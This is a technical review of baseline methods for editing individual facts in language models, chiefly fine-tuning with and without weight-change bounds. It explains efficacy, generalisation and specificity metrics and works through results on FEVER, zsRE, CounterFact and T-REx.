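# Baseline methods for editing facts in language models: fine-tuning, knowledge neurons and hypernetwork editors

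## What a factual edit is and how it is scored

A factual edit changes the weights of a trained language model (the numbers set by training) so that the model gives a new answer about one fact and its other answers stay the same. Researchers write the fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, located in the city of, Seattle). The edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object, for example changing Seattle to Paris. In their survey *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) write the edit as (s, r, o → o\*), where the new object o\* is the edit target. The model receives only a prompt that puts the subject and relation into words, and many prompts can express the same triple.

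People want to edit language models because facts go out of date and because models learn some facts wrongly. De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, give the example of a small question-answering model that named "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia. Retraining on corrected data would fix this, but training a large model is so expensive that few people can repeat it to correct one fact. A small change is also preferable because whoever runs a model in production may have analysed and tested its predictions at length, and De Cao and colleagues argue that an update should keep that work valid. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, instead treat editing mainly as an experiment. If rewriting one layer changes one fact, that is evidence about where the model stores it.

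Some methods keep new facts in an external memory and leave the model's weights unchanged. Among the methods that change the weights, a few older ones are the usual baselines. The simplest is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on the new fact alone, sometimes with a limit on how far the weights may move. The knowledge neurons method modifies the few units that seem to store the fact. KnowledgeEditor (KE) and MEND are hypernetworks, which are networks that output weight changes for another network.

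### Weights, gradients and the MLP layer

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The loss measures how badly the model does on a given answer, and for a prompt x and desired answer y it is usually −log p(y | x). If y is "Paris", a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1.

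The gradient of the loss holds one number per weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. One gradient step moves every weight a little way against its number,

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \alpha \, \nabla_W L,$$

where α, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Fine-tuning repeats such steps until the model gives the wanted answer. The loss above mentions only the new fact. Nothing in it rewards the model for still placing other landmarks in Seattle.

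The models in question are transformers, stacks of similar blocks (48 of them in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that much of this literature uses for tests). Each block has an attention layer, which carries information from one token position to another, and an MLP layer, which works on each position separately. An MLP layer consists of two weight matrices with a nonlinear function σ between them. Leaving out a normalising step, it turns the vector h at a position into

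$$m = W_{\text{proj}} \, \sigma(W_{\text{fc}} \, h).$$

The first matrix and the nonlinearity produce a long vector of activations, one per unit or "neuron", and the second matrix turns these activations into the layer's output.

Many editing methods treat this layer as a key-value memory. In the version introduced by Mor Geva and colleagues, each unit has its own key and value. The key is the input pattern the unit responds to, and the value is a fixed vector from the second matrix that the unit adds to the output when active. Meng and colleagues instead treat the whole vector of activations at the subject's last token as the key k, and the product W_proj k as the value v. Changing the fact then means finding a new second matrix that maps the Space Needle's key to a value that leads to "Paris", while changing the values of other keys as little as possible. Their editor, ROME, does this with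 a closed-form solution that makes a rank-one change to that one matrix.

The rank of a matrix is the number of linearly independent rows it has. A rank-one matrix is a column vector times a row vector, so each of its rows is a multiple of that row vector. A square matrix with 10,000 rows has 100 million entries, but if its rank is one, the 20,000 numbers in the two vectors specify it completely.

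Gradients have this form too. Take a single token, let u be the vector that enters a weight matrix W, and let z = Wu be what comes out. The weight W_ij affects the loss only through z_i, and it does so in proportion to u_j. Writing δ for the gradient of the loss with respect to z, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \delta_i \, u_j, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \nabla_W L = \delta u^{\top}.$$

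Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) based MEND, introduced in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, on this identity. With several tokens, the gradient is a sum of such products, one per token, so its rank can be as high as the number of tokens.

The formula also shows why editing one fact at a time is hard. After one step, some other input u′ to the same matrix gives

$$(W - \alpha \delta u^{\top})\, u' = W u' - \alpha \,(u^{\top} u')\, \delta.$$

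The output for u′ shifts in the same direction δ, by an amount that depends on how much u′ overlaps with u. A rewording of the Space Needle question should overlap a lot, so its output should shift too, as intended. A question about another Seattle landmark may also overlap, and the shift then damages an answer that should stay the same.

One more tool is needed, a way to say how far an edit has moved the model's outputs. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the original model's probabilities p with the edited model's probabilities q for the same prompt:

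$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{c} p(c) \log \frac{p(c)}{q(c)},$$

where c runs over the possible answers. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they part. (It is not a distance in the strict sense, since swapping p and q changes the result.) Suppose the original model gives one answer 0.9 and another 0.1. If the edited model gives 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.04; if it gives 0.1 and 0.9, about 1.76. The first change would not show up in a count of correct answers, because the top answer is the same as before. KE and MEND both use KL divergence during training to hold unrelated outputs in place. For free-text answers the sum has far too many terms, so in practice both methods estimate it from a small sample of them.

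### Efficacy, generalisation and specificity

Efficacy, generalisation and specificity have become the standard measures of an edit. *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) defines them in a form that many later papers follow. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model's most probable answer to the edit prompt is the edit target. Generalisation is the same share for rewordings of that prompt. Specificity is the share of prompts about unrelated facts on which the edited and original models give the same output.

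The names are a nuisance, because nearly every group has its own.

| Source | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Cao and colleagues | success rate | equivalence accuracy | retain accuracy |
| Mitchell and colleagues | reliability | generality | locality, measured as "drawdown" |
| Meng and colleagues | efficacy score | paraphrase score | neighbourhood score |
| Yao and colleagues | reliability | generalization | locality |
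| Wang and colleagues | accuracy | generality | locality |

Reliability, generality and locality have mostly become the standard terms. *SCAN* (2026) and *ROSE* (2026), two papers on editing a model repeatedly, both use them. But older work can use the same words differently. De Cao and colleagues want an editor to have "reliability", meaning that it changes a fact without disturbing the rest, and "generality", meaning that it works on models that haven't been specially prepared for editing.

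Mitchell and colleagues' main metric, "edit success", is the average accuracy over the edit prompt and its rewordings together, so it mixes efficacy with generalisation. If an editor succeeds on every edit prompt and on 60% of rewordings, its efficacy is 100%, but its edit success is 80% with one rewording per edit and 64% with nine. Edit success therefore cannot be compared directly with another method's efficacy. The two metrics are also easy to confuse because Mitchell and colleagues abbreviate edit success as ES, while Meng and colleagues use ES for the efficacy score.

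Specificity can be measured against either the original model's answers or the correct ones. Retain accuracy compares the edited model's answers with the original model's, right or wrong. *HoReN* (2026) does the same, so an unedited model scores 100% by definition. On the zsRE dataset, Meng and colleagues instead compare the edited model's answers with the correct ones. Unedited GPT-2 XL scores only 24.2% on the unrelated questions, so an edited model that scores 24% has lost almost nothing. Drawdown is the fall in accuracy after editing or, for free text, the rise in perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token).

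De Cao and colleagues prefer the comparison with the original answers. They make the good argument that accuracy falls only when right answers turn wrong. Their question-answering model was right on 22.1% of questions, so an edit could replace any number of its wrong answers with other wrong answers without lowering accuracy.

Recent papers often also measure the edited model's general ability by its scores on ordinary tasks. *KLOD* (2026), for example, averages scores across five test sets that include school mathematics, translation and open question answering.

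### FEVER and zsRE

The first two editing tests began life as something else. FEVER is a fact-checking dataset of short claims that a model must label true or false. De Cao and colleagues took a version with 104,966 training and 10,444 validation claims and trained a BERT model (an early transformer with 110 million parameters) to label them, which it did with 77.1% accuracy. An edit flips one label. Mitchell and colleagues used the same data but drew each new label by a coin toss, so roughly half of their FEVER edits should ask for the answer the model already gives. One of their records looks like this:

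- edit: "Nepal borders France", new label "yes";
- rewording: "Nepal is bordered by France", new label "yes";
- unrelated claim: "Belgium is made up of three regions."

FEVER doesn't include rewordings of its claims, so De Cao and colleagues generated them by machine-translating each claim into German and back. They kept only the rewordings for which the unedited model gave the same prediction as for the original claim.

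zsRE (short for zero-shot relation extraction) is a set of questions about entities. De Cao and colleagues chose it because people had written rewordings for part of it, about 30%, and they filled in the rest by back-translation. After they re-split the data it held 244,173 training and 27,644 validation questions. A sample record:

- edit: "Which continent is Mount Andrews on?", edit target "South America";
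- rewording: "In which continent is Mount Andrews located?", same target;
- unrelated question: one about which fictional work Dennis Rickman belongs to, answer "EastEnders".

De Cao and colleagues had their question-answering model list its most probable answers, dropped the first and used the others as edit targets. These targets are plausible, such as one continent in place of another, but the model already assigns them fairly high probability. Meng and colleagues' version of zsRE instead uses the true answers as targets, such as 1958 for the year the Panzer 58 tank entered service. Unedited GPT-2 XL already gives 22.2% of these answers.

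*Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) describes how zsRE answers are scored. Each token of the target counts as correct if it is the model's most probable token at that point. The score for the question is the fraction of target tokens that are correct, so a four-token answer with three tokens right scores 0.75.

### CounterFact

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact because they found zsRE too easy, and because its unrelated questions are a poor detector of damage. Those questions are random picks from a very large pool, and an edit is far likelier to spill over onto subjects that resemble the edited one. CounterFact has 21,919 records covering 20,391 subjects and 749 objects. Every edit target in it is false, and false facts tend to start with a low probability. A record has one edit prompt, two paraphrase prompts and ten neighbourhood prompts,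 which ask about other subjects that share the edited fact's original object. In record 1067 the request is to move a Turkish university to Scotland:

- edit: "The headquarters of Gazi University is in", old object "Ankara", edit target "Glasgow";
- paraphrase prompt: "Gazi University is headquartered in";
- neighbourhood prompt: "Turkish Historical Society is headquartered in", where the answer should remain "Ankara".

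The ten neighbourhood prompts do not always cover ten different subjects; in this record, two of them are about the same bank. Each record also has prompts for free text, such as "Gazi University's headquarters is surrounded by". Meng and colleagues use the model's responses to measure whether it still writes fluently and consistently with the new fact.

Unlike zsRE, CounterFact scores an edit by comparing the probabilities of the new object and the old one. The edit counts as effective if p(Glasgow) is greater than p(Ankara) after the edit prompt, and paraphrase prompts are scored the same way. On neighbourhood prompts, p(Ankara) has to be greater than p(Glasgow). Neither object has to be the model's top answer. If an edited model gave Glasgow 3%, Ankara 2% and London 20%, the edit would count as a success even though the model's most likely answer would be London.

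The choice of scoring method makes a large difference even for an unedited model. Pohl and colleagues ran GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on CounterFact without any edit. It passed 61.4% of the test cases when the wanted answer only had to be likelier than one alternative, but scored 9.5% when the wanted answer's tokens had to be the most likely of all. The first figure is so high partly because the right response to neighbourhood prompts is to leave the model's answer unchanged. Some later papers drop the two-way comparison. Yao and colleagues and *SCAN* require the edit target to be the top answer, so their CounterFact efficacy scores reflect a stricter test than those from Meng and colleagues.

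To rank editors by a single figure, Meng and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the efficacy score (ES), the paraphrase score (PS) and the neighbourhood score (NS):

$$S = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{ES} + \dfrac{1}{PS} + \dfrac{1}{NS}}.$$

Unedited GPT-2 XL has an efficacy of 22.2, a generalisation of 24.7 and a specificity of 78.1. The reciprocals add up to 0.0450 + 0.0405 + 0.0128 = 0.0983, so the overall score is 3 / 0.0983 = 30.5. The score is well above zero because the model already gives the false object a higher probability than the true one for about a fifth of the records, and gives the correct object the higher probability for most of the neighbours. On the edit prompts, the true object leads the false one by only 4.8 percentage points on average. GPT-J, which is larger, starts lower, at 23.6, mostly because it gives the true object the higher probability more often, which counts as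 a failed edit.

An editor that succeeded on every edit prompt and every paraphrase, and left GPT-2 XL's neighbourhood answers unchanged, would score 91.5, so the top of the scale is not quite 100 either.

A harmonic mean stays close to its lowest component. An editor with 100 for efficacy, 100 for generalisation and 5 for specificity would score 13.6, well below the unedited model, and some real editors also score below it. Other papers average differently. *HoReN* uses a geometric mean of the three measures, which would give unedited GPT-2 XL 35.0. *KLOD* uses a plain average and adds general ability as a fourth measure. A plain average of unedited GPT-2 XL's three CounterFact figures alone would be 41.7.

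## Fine-tuning on the new fact without limits

Fine-tuning (FT) starts from the trained weights and takes gradient steps to minimise the loss on the new fact, −log p(o\* | x), where x is the edit prompt and o\* is the edit target. If the target has several tokens, its log-probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities.

In *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020) averaged this loss over several sentences that state the changed facts. They also considered correcting all the training text and retraining the model, but this is expensive, it is hard to find every passage that mentions a fact, and the model would learn the new facts no better than it learned the old ones. A BERT model trained on random samples from the whole updated dataset got only about 50% of the changed facts right, roughly its accuracy on facts in general. A model trained on the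 changed facts alone gets far more of them right.

Researchers must still choose an optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates), which weights to train, and when to stop. Different groups made different choices, so "FT" is not quite the same baseline from paper to paper.

| | Zhu and colleagues | De Cao and colleagues | Meng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts changed at once | 32 or more | 1 | 1 |
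| Optimiser | Adam | RMSProp | Adam |
| Weights trained | one block, or all | one layer, or all | second MLP matrix of one layer |
| Training stops | after a set number of passes (10 in a run with 512 facts) | when the answer changes, or after 100 steps | when the loss reaches 0.03 |

Fact-checking has only two labels, so De Cao and colleagues stop training once the new label's probability is just over 50%. Meng and colleagues train the model much further, to a loss of 0.03, which corresponds to a probability of e^(−0.03), or about 97%.

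The last two groups also searched for the best layer. De Cao and colleagues compared layers on part of their validation data, and the first layer performed best on both of their tasks. Meng and colleagues tested layers on 50 CounterFact records and, with specificity in mind, chose layer 1 for GPT-2 XL and layer 21 for GPT-J. They note that training only MLP weights already gives FT an advantage over training without selecting which weights to change.

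De Cao and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, and Meng and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁴. Even at these small rates, the first step moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by about the same amount, because Adam and RMSProp divide each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its size. At the first step the estimate comes from that same gradient, so the division leaves little more than the sign. With Adam the amount is the learning rate, so Meng and colleagues' first step moves each of the roughly 10 million weights in the GPT-2 XL matrix by about 0.0005. In De Cao and colleagues' question-answering model, most edits needed only one step, and fine-tuning changed all the layers almost uniformly, even though the gradients were largest in the first encoder layer and the last decoder layer.

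### Why a change to one fact spreads

Under plain gradient descent, a step on the edit prompt shifts a weight matrix's output for another input u′ in proportion to uᵀu′, the dot product of u′ with the edit prompt's input u. Suppose all inputs have length 1, so that the edit prompt's dot product with itself is 1. Suppose also that its dot product is 0.9 with a rewording of the Space Needle prompt, 0.8 with a prompt about another Seattle landmark, and 0.1 with an unrelated prompt. The step then shifts the outputs for these three prompts by 90%, 80% and 10% as much as it shifts the edit prompt's output.

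The effect of fine-tuning on the answers depends on how long training continues. Let W be the model's last matrix, whose outputs are the logits (the scores that the model converts into probabilities), and suppose that only "Seattle" and "Paris" are possible answers. The difference between their logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so if Seattle's logit starts 4 higher on every prompt, Paris starts with a probability of about 2%. The next table gives the probability of Paris on each prompt for three stopping points in training.

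| Edit prompt | Rewording | Neighbour | Unrelated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 42% | 32% | 3% |
| 67% | 56% | 44% | 3% |
| 97% | 94% | 88% | 4% |

If training stops as soon as the answer flips, the model still gives the old answer to the reworded prompt. Stopping at 97% corrects that answer but also changes the other landmark's location to Paris. Only stopping between 61% and 73% gets both right, and nobody running an edit knows this range in advance. If the prompt about the other landmark were as similar to the edit prompt as the rewording is, no stopping point would get both right.

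A shift in the logits also matters more for some answers than for others. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, work out how one step on an answer y to prompt x changes the log-probability of another answer y′ to prompt x′. The part that comes from the model's last matrix is

$$\Delta \log p(y' \mid x') \approx \alpha\,(g^{\top}g')\,(u^{\top}u').$$

The vector g has one entry per token in the vocabulary. The entry for the token being taught is 1 minus its predicted probability, and every other entry is the negative of that token's predicted probability. The vector g′ is defined the same way for the other prompt and its answer. A second term, for the layers below, has a similar structure.

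Suppose the model gives Seattle a probability of 0.95 and Paris 0.01 on the edit prompt. Training it to answer Paris makes g −0.95 at Seattle and +0.99 at Paris. If the model gives Seattle 0.8 and Paris 0.05 for the other landmark, the entries of g′ are +0.2 and −0.05. The dot product of the two vectors is about −0.24, so the probability of Seattle falls there as well. For a prompt about the capital of Japan, g′ is close to zero at both Seattle and Paris, so the step barely changes that answer even if the inputs are fairly similar. This is a good reason to test specificity on neighbourhood prompts, which share the edited fact's original answer. Ren and colleagues find that the similarity between inputs is usually positive, so the sign of the effect mostly depends on g and g′.

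This analysis idealises an edit as one gradient step on one layer. It still holds for several plain gradient steps on a single matrix, because the layers below stay frozen, so u stays the same and the shifts add up. Real edits differ in that prompts have several tokens, nonlinear layers follow the edited one, and training all layers changes u. Adaptive optimisers also change the formula. With one token, Adam's first step shifts the output for u′ in proportion to the dot product of u′ with the signs of u, so overlap still matters but is measured more crudely.

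### Does similarity predict the damage?

Evidence from real models supports the general picture but not every part of it. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, edited one fact in each of 1,000 pairs and measured how much the model's output changed for the other. They compared this change with the cosine similarity of the two prompts' hidden states in one middle layer before the edit. Rank correlations ranged from 0.70 to 0.92 across three models and five editors. These correlations are strong, but the researchers picked pairs to cover a wide range of output changes, which tends to raise a correlation. The editors were ROME and its relatives, so the result applies to fine-tuning only by analogy.

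Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, compared the gradients of facts instead, again with ROME and a relative of it. When a second fact should change along with the edited one, the change was more successful if the two facts had more similar gradients, with correlations as high as 0.85. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the models tended to answer "Syria" when asked which language he speaks, and also completed "Leonardo is not a citizen of" with "Syria". But Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation on questions whose answers should stay the same, so gradient similarity did not predict the damage that matters most for specificity.

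Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) study fine-tuning in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*. They trained four models from the Qwen and Gemma families with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small low-rank addition to them. For each false fact, they used 150 questions about it and 500 about other things, which were included partly to protect the model's other answers. They then tested the model on facts up to five links away in a graph of Wikipedia facts, counting only those it had answered correctly before training.

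About 36% of these answers became wrong. Similar names, such as Apple Inc. and Apple Corps, made errors more likely. The rate was 64% for the most similar pairs of names and 35% for the least similar. But the most similar pairs made up under 1% of about 139,000 pairs, and the overall correlation between name similarity and damage was only 0.05. In all four models, answers shared by many facts were also more likely to become wrong. These results are consistent with the dot-product explanation, since two prompts can have similar hidden states without similar wording, so searching for names that resemble the edited one won't reliably find the facts at risk.

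### One layer or all of them

De Cao and colleagues tested plain fine-tuning on both of their tasks, using BERT for fact-checking and BART, a text-generating model with 139 million parameters, for question answering. All figures are percentages, and the generalisation scores were measured on machine-generated rewordings.

| Task and weights trained | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
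| Fact-checking, first layer | 100.0 | 42.2 | 99.4 |
| Fact-checking, all layers | 100.0 | 95.6 | 87.0 |
| Question answering, first layer | 98.7 | 89.9 | 91.4 |
| Question answering, all layers | 100.0 | 97.8 | 67.6 |

The efficacy column is not very informative, because training continues until the answer changes or 100 steps have passed. The other two columns move in opposite directions. On fact-checking, training only the first layer changes almost none of the other labels, but more than half of the rewordings also keep their old label. Training all layers changes the label for nearly all the rewordings, but it also changes 13% of the other labels.

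Mitchell and colleagues say that fine-tuning on a single example overfits, and that this harms both specificity and generalisation. In De Cao and colleagues' results, each setting mainly harms one of the two. The first-layer edit on fact-checking overfits in the usual sense, since the model learns the new label for only one wording. The all-layer edit also changes predictions it should leave alone.

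Step size may be part of the reason. If one adaptive step moves every weight by a similar amount, a step on all layers changes the output much more than a step on one layer. An all-layer edit can then go well past the point where the answer flips, as in the 97% row of the Seattle example, while a one-layer edit can stop just past it. De Cao and colleagues did not test this explanation. The obvious test would be to use a smaller learning rate for the all-layer runs.

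Fine-tuning all layers harms question answering more than fact-checking. De Cao and colleagues attribute this to the form of the answers. A fact-checking model's probability can move a long way without crossing 50%, so the label stays the same. A generated answer is a sequence of tokens, and a slight change in the weights can make a different sequence the most probable. The fact-checking figure therefore understates the damage. When De Cao and colleagues plotted the model's scores before and after an all-layer edit, the scores had shifted considerably even for many claims whose labels had not changed.

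A specificity of 67.6% is very low for a single edit. On the full zsRE validation set, it would amount to about 9,000 changed answers. Accuracy fell by only about one percentage point, so anyone looking at accuracy alone would have missed nearly all of these changes.

### Catastrophic forgetting after 32 edits

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier learning when a network trains on something new. Zhu and colleagues found it after changing 32 of 34,039 facts, fewer than one in a thousand, although people usually discuss it in connection with whole new tasks.

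Their facts came from T-REx, a dataset that matches Wikipedia sentences with triples. A training sentence might describe Natalie Lowe as a professional dancer from Sydney, with "Sydney" blanked out, and the test prompt asks where she was born. To change the fact, they replaced Sydney with another birthplace, drawn at random according to how often each occurs in the data. The test wording always differed from the training wording, so their accuracy on changed facts measures generalisation more than efficacy.

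They first trained BERT-Base, which has 12 blocks, on the original facts, raising its accuracy from 28.9% to 50.5%. Then they trained a single block on the sentences for the 32 changed facts, with no limit on how much its weights could change. The results are averages over five runs.

| Block trained | Accuracy on changed facts | Accuracy on all other facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (first) | 77.5% | 0.4% |
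| 5 (middle) | 77.5% | 15.1% |
| 11 (last) | 82.5% | 1.1% |

Even in the best case, the model lost 70% of its earlier accuracy on facts that the edit was not meant to change. Its accuracy on the changed facts should also be discounted somewhat, because a BERT model with random weights, trained on the same sentences, got about 20% of them right. Some of the changed facts were therefore learnable without any previous knowledge of language.

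Zhu and colleagues rank methods by the plain average of the two accuracies. Training the first block scores 38.9, while leaving the model alone would score about 25, assuming it produced none of the new answers. An edit that wipes out almost everything the model had learned about other facts therefore scores higher than no edit, which is a strong argument against the plain average.

The loss is far worse than anything in De Cao and colleagues' results, but the experiments differ in several ways. Zhu and colleagues trained on about a thousand sentences and did not stop when an answer changed. They also drew their new answers at random, while De Cao and colleagues chose from the model's own list of likely answers. The random answers probably required larger changes to the model. The measurements differed too, since one group counted correct answers and the other counted unchanged ones. Still,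 training only a single block clearly isn't enough to protect other facts if the training goes on for long.

Ren and colleagues measure how strongly an update contradicts the model by the squared length of the vector g, which they call the update's "energy". The energy approaches its maximum of 2 when the model is almost certain of one answer and is trained on another. For the Space Needle edit above, with Seattle at 0.95 and Paris at 0.01, it is about 0.95² + 0.99² = 1.88. In ordinary fine-tuning, leaving out updates with energy above 1.8 or 1.5 reduced this abrupt forgetting and changed the score on the new task, school mathematics, by at most 2.6 points. This method can't be used to edit a fact the model is confident about, because it would leave out the edit itself.

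Newer and larger models can forget just as badly. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned two of the models they studied on 100 CounterFact edits at once, then retested them on questions about other entities that they had previously answered correctly. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model got 90% of those questions wrong, and the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model got 77% wrong. On MQuAKE-CF, another set of false facts, the Qwen model again lost 90% of its correct answers, but the Gemma model lost only 9%. The damage depends heavily on the model and the data.

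Fine-tuning's poor record may not be entirely due to the method itself. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) describes ordinary optimisers as "surprisingly strong" baselines for updating a model's beliefs, although learned editors could beat them in harder settings. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, attribute much of the poor record to training on each fact until the model learns it before moving on to the next.

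Zhu and colleagues tried to prevent forgetting by mixing equal numbers of changed and unchanged facts in every batch, but the model still forgot unchanged facts. Training repeated the small set of changed facts many times while covering only a fraction of the others. Mitchell and colleagues improved specificity by continuing to train on the original data during the edit, but the edits still generalised poorly, and the method requires access to the full training set. Zhu and colleagues got better results than with mixed batches by training on the changed facts alone and limiting how much each weight could change.

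## Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes

Ideally, a limit on fine-tuning would apply to the damage itself. Zhu and colleagues began with a condition of that kind: make the loss on the changed facts as low as possible while the average loss on the unchanged facts rises by no more than a small amount δ. Let θ₀ stand for the original weights and θ for the new ones, with m training sentences about changed facts and n about unchanged ones. The problem is then

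$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{m} \sum_{x \,\in\, \text{changed}} L(x;\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{n} \sum_{x' \in\, \text{unchanged}} \big[ L(x';\theta) - L(x';\theta_0) \big] \le \delta.$$

Enforcing this condition takes a lot of computation. T-REx has about 1.28 million training sentences, and nearly all of them are about unchanged facts. A run that changes 512 facts takes 1,120 training steps, so checking the condition after every step would require processing about 1.4 billion sentences.

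Zhu and colleagues therefore limited the distance between the old and new weights, ‖θ − θ₀‖ ≤ δ. The loss on other facts is a continuous function of the weights, so a small enough change in the weights can raise it only slightly. Checking the distance takes almost no time and requires no data about other facts. But continuity guarantees only that some safe distance exists, without giving its value, and the edit may require a larger change.

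### Clipping weights back to the bound

Zhu and colleagues tried two measures of distance. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of all squared changes, and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any single weight. If each of 10 million weights moves by 0.0005, the L∞ distance is 0.0005 and the L2 distance is about 1.6. An L2 bound of 1.6 would also allow one weight to move by 1.6 if the rest stayed still, but an L∞ bound of 0.0005 would not. In their experiments the L∞ norm gave consistently more stable results, though they don't explain why. Later papers use fine-tuning with an L∞ bound as a baseline and call it FT+L.

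The training procedure is projected gradient descent. Each step starts as an ordinary Adam step on the changed facts, which gives provisional weights θ̃. The projection then replaces these with the nearest weights that satisfy the bound. For the L∞ norm, this means clipping each weight separately:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \min\{\max\{\tilde{\theta} - \theta_0,\, -\delta\},\, \delta\}.$$

Suppose a weight starts at 0.1200 and δ is 0.0010, so the weight must stay between 0.1190 and 0.1210. If an Adam step moves it from 0.1207 to 0.1212, clipping sets it back to 0.1210. If the next step lowers it by 0.0004, it becomes 0.1206 and needs no clipping. The range is always based on the original weight, so it limits the total change however long training lasts.

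An L2 projection instead shrinks all the changes by the same factor, so the direction of the update stays the same. If the L2 norm of the changes is 2.0 and the bound is 1.6, every weight keeps 80% of its change. L∞ clipping alters the direction because it cuts only the largest changes.

Meng and colleagues also clip at every step. Adam's first step moves each weight by about the learning rate, which they set to 0.0005. This equals their bound for GPT-2 XL but is ten times their bound of 0.00005 for GPT-J. On GPT-J, clipping after the first step therefore leaves almost every weight of the trained matrix exactly at its upper or lower limit, so the update at that point contains only the sign of each weight's gradient.

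### How tight the bound should be

The model can't learn the new facts if the bound is too tight, and a bound that is too loose has no effect. Zhu and colleagues report three settings for 32 changed facts, in which they trained the first block of a BERT-Base model that had not previously been trained on T-REx. The last row shows the same run without a bound.

| Bound δ | Accuracy on changed facts | Accuracy on all other facts |
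|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 15.6% | 27.8% |
| 0.002 | 58.1% | 23.5% |
| 0.004 | 71.3% | 17.7% |
| none | 75.0% | 0.3% |

The unedited model gets 28.9% of the facts right. Doubling the bound from 0.001 to 0.002 raises accuracy on the changed facts by 42 points and lowers accuracy on the other facts by about 4 points, which is a good tradeoff. Removing the bound raises accuracy on the changed facts by less than 4 points compared with a bound of 0.004, and it eliminates nearly all accuracy on the other facts.

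Zhu and colleagues chose δ by the plain average of the two accuracies, which favours 0.004 (44.5, against 40.8 for 0.002). At 0.004, the model loses more than a third of its earlier accuracy on facts that were not meant to change. Someone who cared more about those facts would choose 0.002.

A good bound for one model or task may be wrong for another. *REVS* (2024) tests FT+L on a different task, making models stop giving out email addresses and social security numbers. It uses four bounds between 0.000033 and 0.000071, one for each combination of two models and two datasets. These bounds may have had no effect. The learning rates are around 10⁻⁷ and training lasts ten steps, so with Adam a weight would move by at most about 5% of its bound.

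Some papers use the name FT-L for methods that set no hard limit on weight changes. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) uses it for training a single layer without clipping. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) describes FT-L as fine-tuning with weight decay, which is a soft penalty. Scores reported under this name in different papers may therefore come from different methods.

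### Results on T-REx

The best result for BERT-Base with 32 changed facts came from first training the model on the original T-REx facts and then training only its last block on the changed ones, with a bound on how much the weights could change. This model got 77.8% of the changed facts and 43.4% of the unchanged facts right. Without the bound, training the same block gave 82.5% on the changed facts but only 1.1% on the unchanged ones.

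This is a large improvement, but the edit is still far from specific. Accuracy on the other facts fell by 7 percentage points, from 50.5% before the edit. Across about 34,000 facts, that is a net loss of about 2,400 correct answers, or 75 for every fact changed. The figures also slightly overstate the method's performance, because Zhu and colleagues selected the bound using the same average accuracy that they report.

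Among other models, the loss of accuracy on unchanged facts varied widely. ALBERT, which uses the same weights in every block and so can't confine the change to one of them, reached 75.4% on the changed facts but fell from 48.0% to 25.6% on the rest. FaE, which has a separate memory of facts stored as triples, reached 75.0% on the changed facts and fell only from 60.4% to 57.4% on the rest. The triples are easy to rewrite, but rewriting them without fine-tuning got only 46.9% of the changed facts right, probably because the rest of the network still favoured the old answers.

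Accuracy falls as more facts are changed. With 512 changed facts, training BERT-Base's last block gives 69.9% accuracy on those facts and 14.7% on the others. Zhu and colleagues tested up to 2,048 facts on zsRE, and accuracy again fell on both groups, with a larger drop on the unchanged facts.

The best block to train also shifts from the last to the first as the number of facts grows. Even with 32 facts, the first block is best if the model has not already been trained on T-REx. A block that works well in one experiment may therefore not work well in another.

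Zhu and colleagues think the decline happens because one block has too little capacity for so many changes. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) gives some reason to doubt this. In its baseline, fine-tuning one layer of GPT-J on 10,000 edits gives near-perfect efficacy but low specificity. That layer can store the new answers, so the difficulty is adding them without disturbing the old ones. But GPT-J is about 50 times the size of BERT-Base, so the capacity explanation may still hold for the smaller model.

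The same baseline replaces the hard bound with weight decay, but the best decay strength still depends heavily on the number of edits. More edits require larger weight changes, so a bound tuned for one edit will probably be too tight for a thousand.

Zhu and colleagues also combined the limit on weight changes with batches that mix changed and unchanged facts. Such batches had not prevented forgetting on their own. The next table compares this combination with training on only the changed facts, when 512 facts are changed. Each cell gives accuracy on changed facts, then accuracy on all other facts.

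| Block trained | Changed facts alone | Mixed batches |
|---|---|---|
| First | 72.9% / 21.1% | 73.3% / 18.5% |
| Middle | 71.1% / 16.2% | 76.0% / 8.7% |
| Last | 69.9% / 14.7% | 70.6% / 15.3% |

They write that mixing improves the best results by a small margin, but these figures don't show that. Mixing helps slightly on the last block and hurts on the other two, and the best average comes from the first block without mixing. With 32 facts, the results are nearly equal, at 60.6 without mixing and 60.4 with it. During ten passes over the sentences about changed facts, the model trains on only about a tenth of the sentences about unchanged ones.

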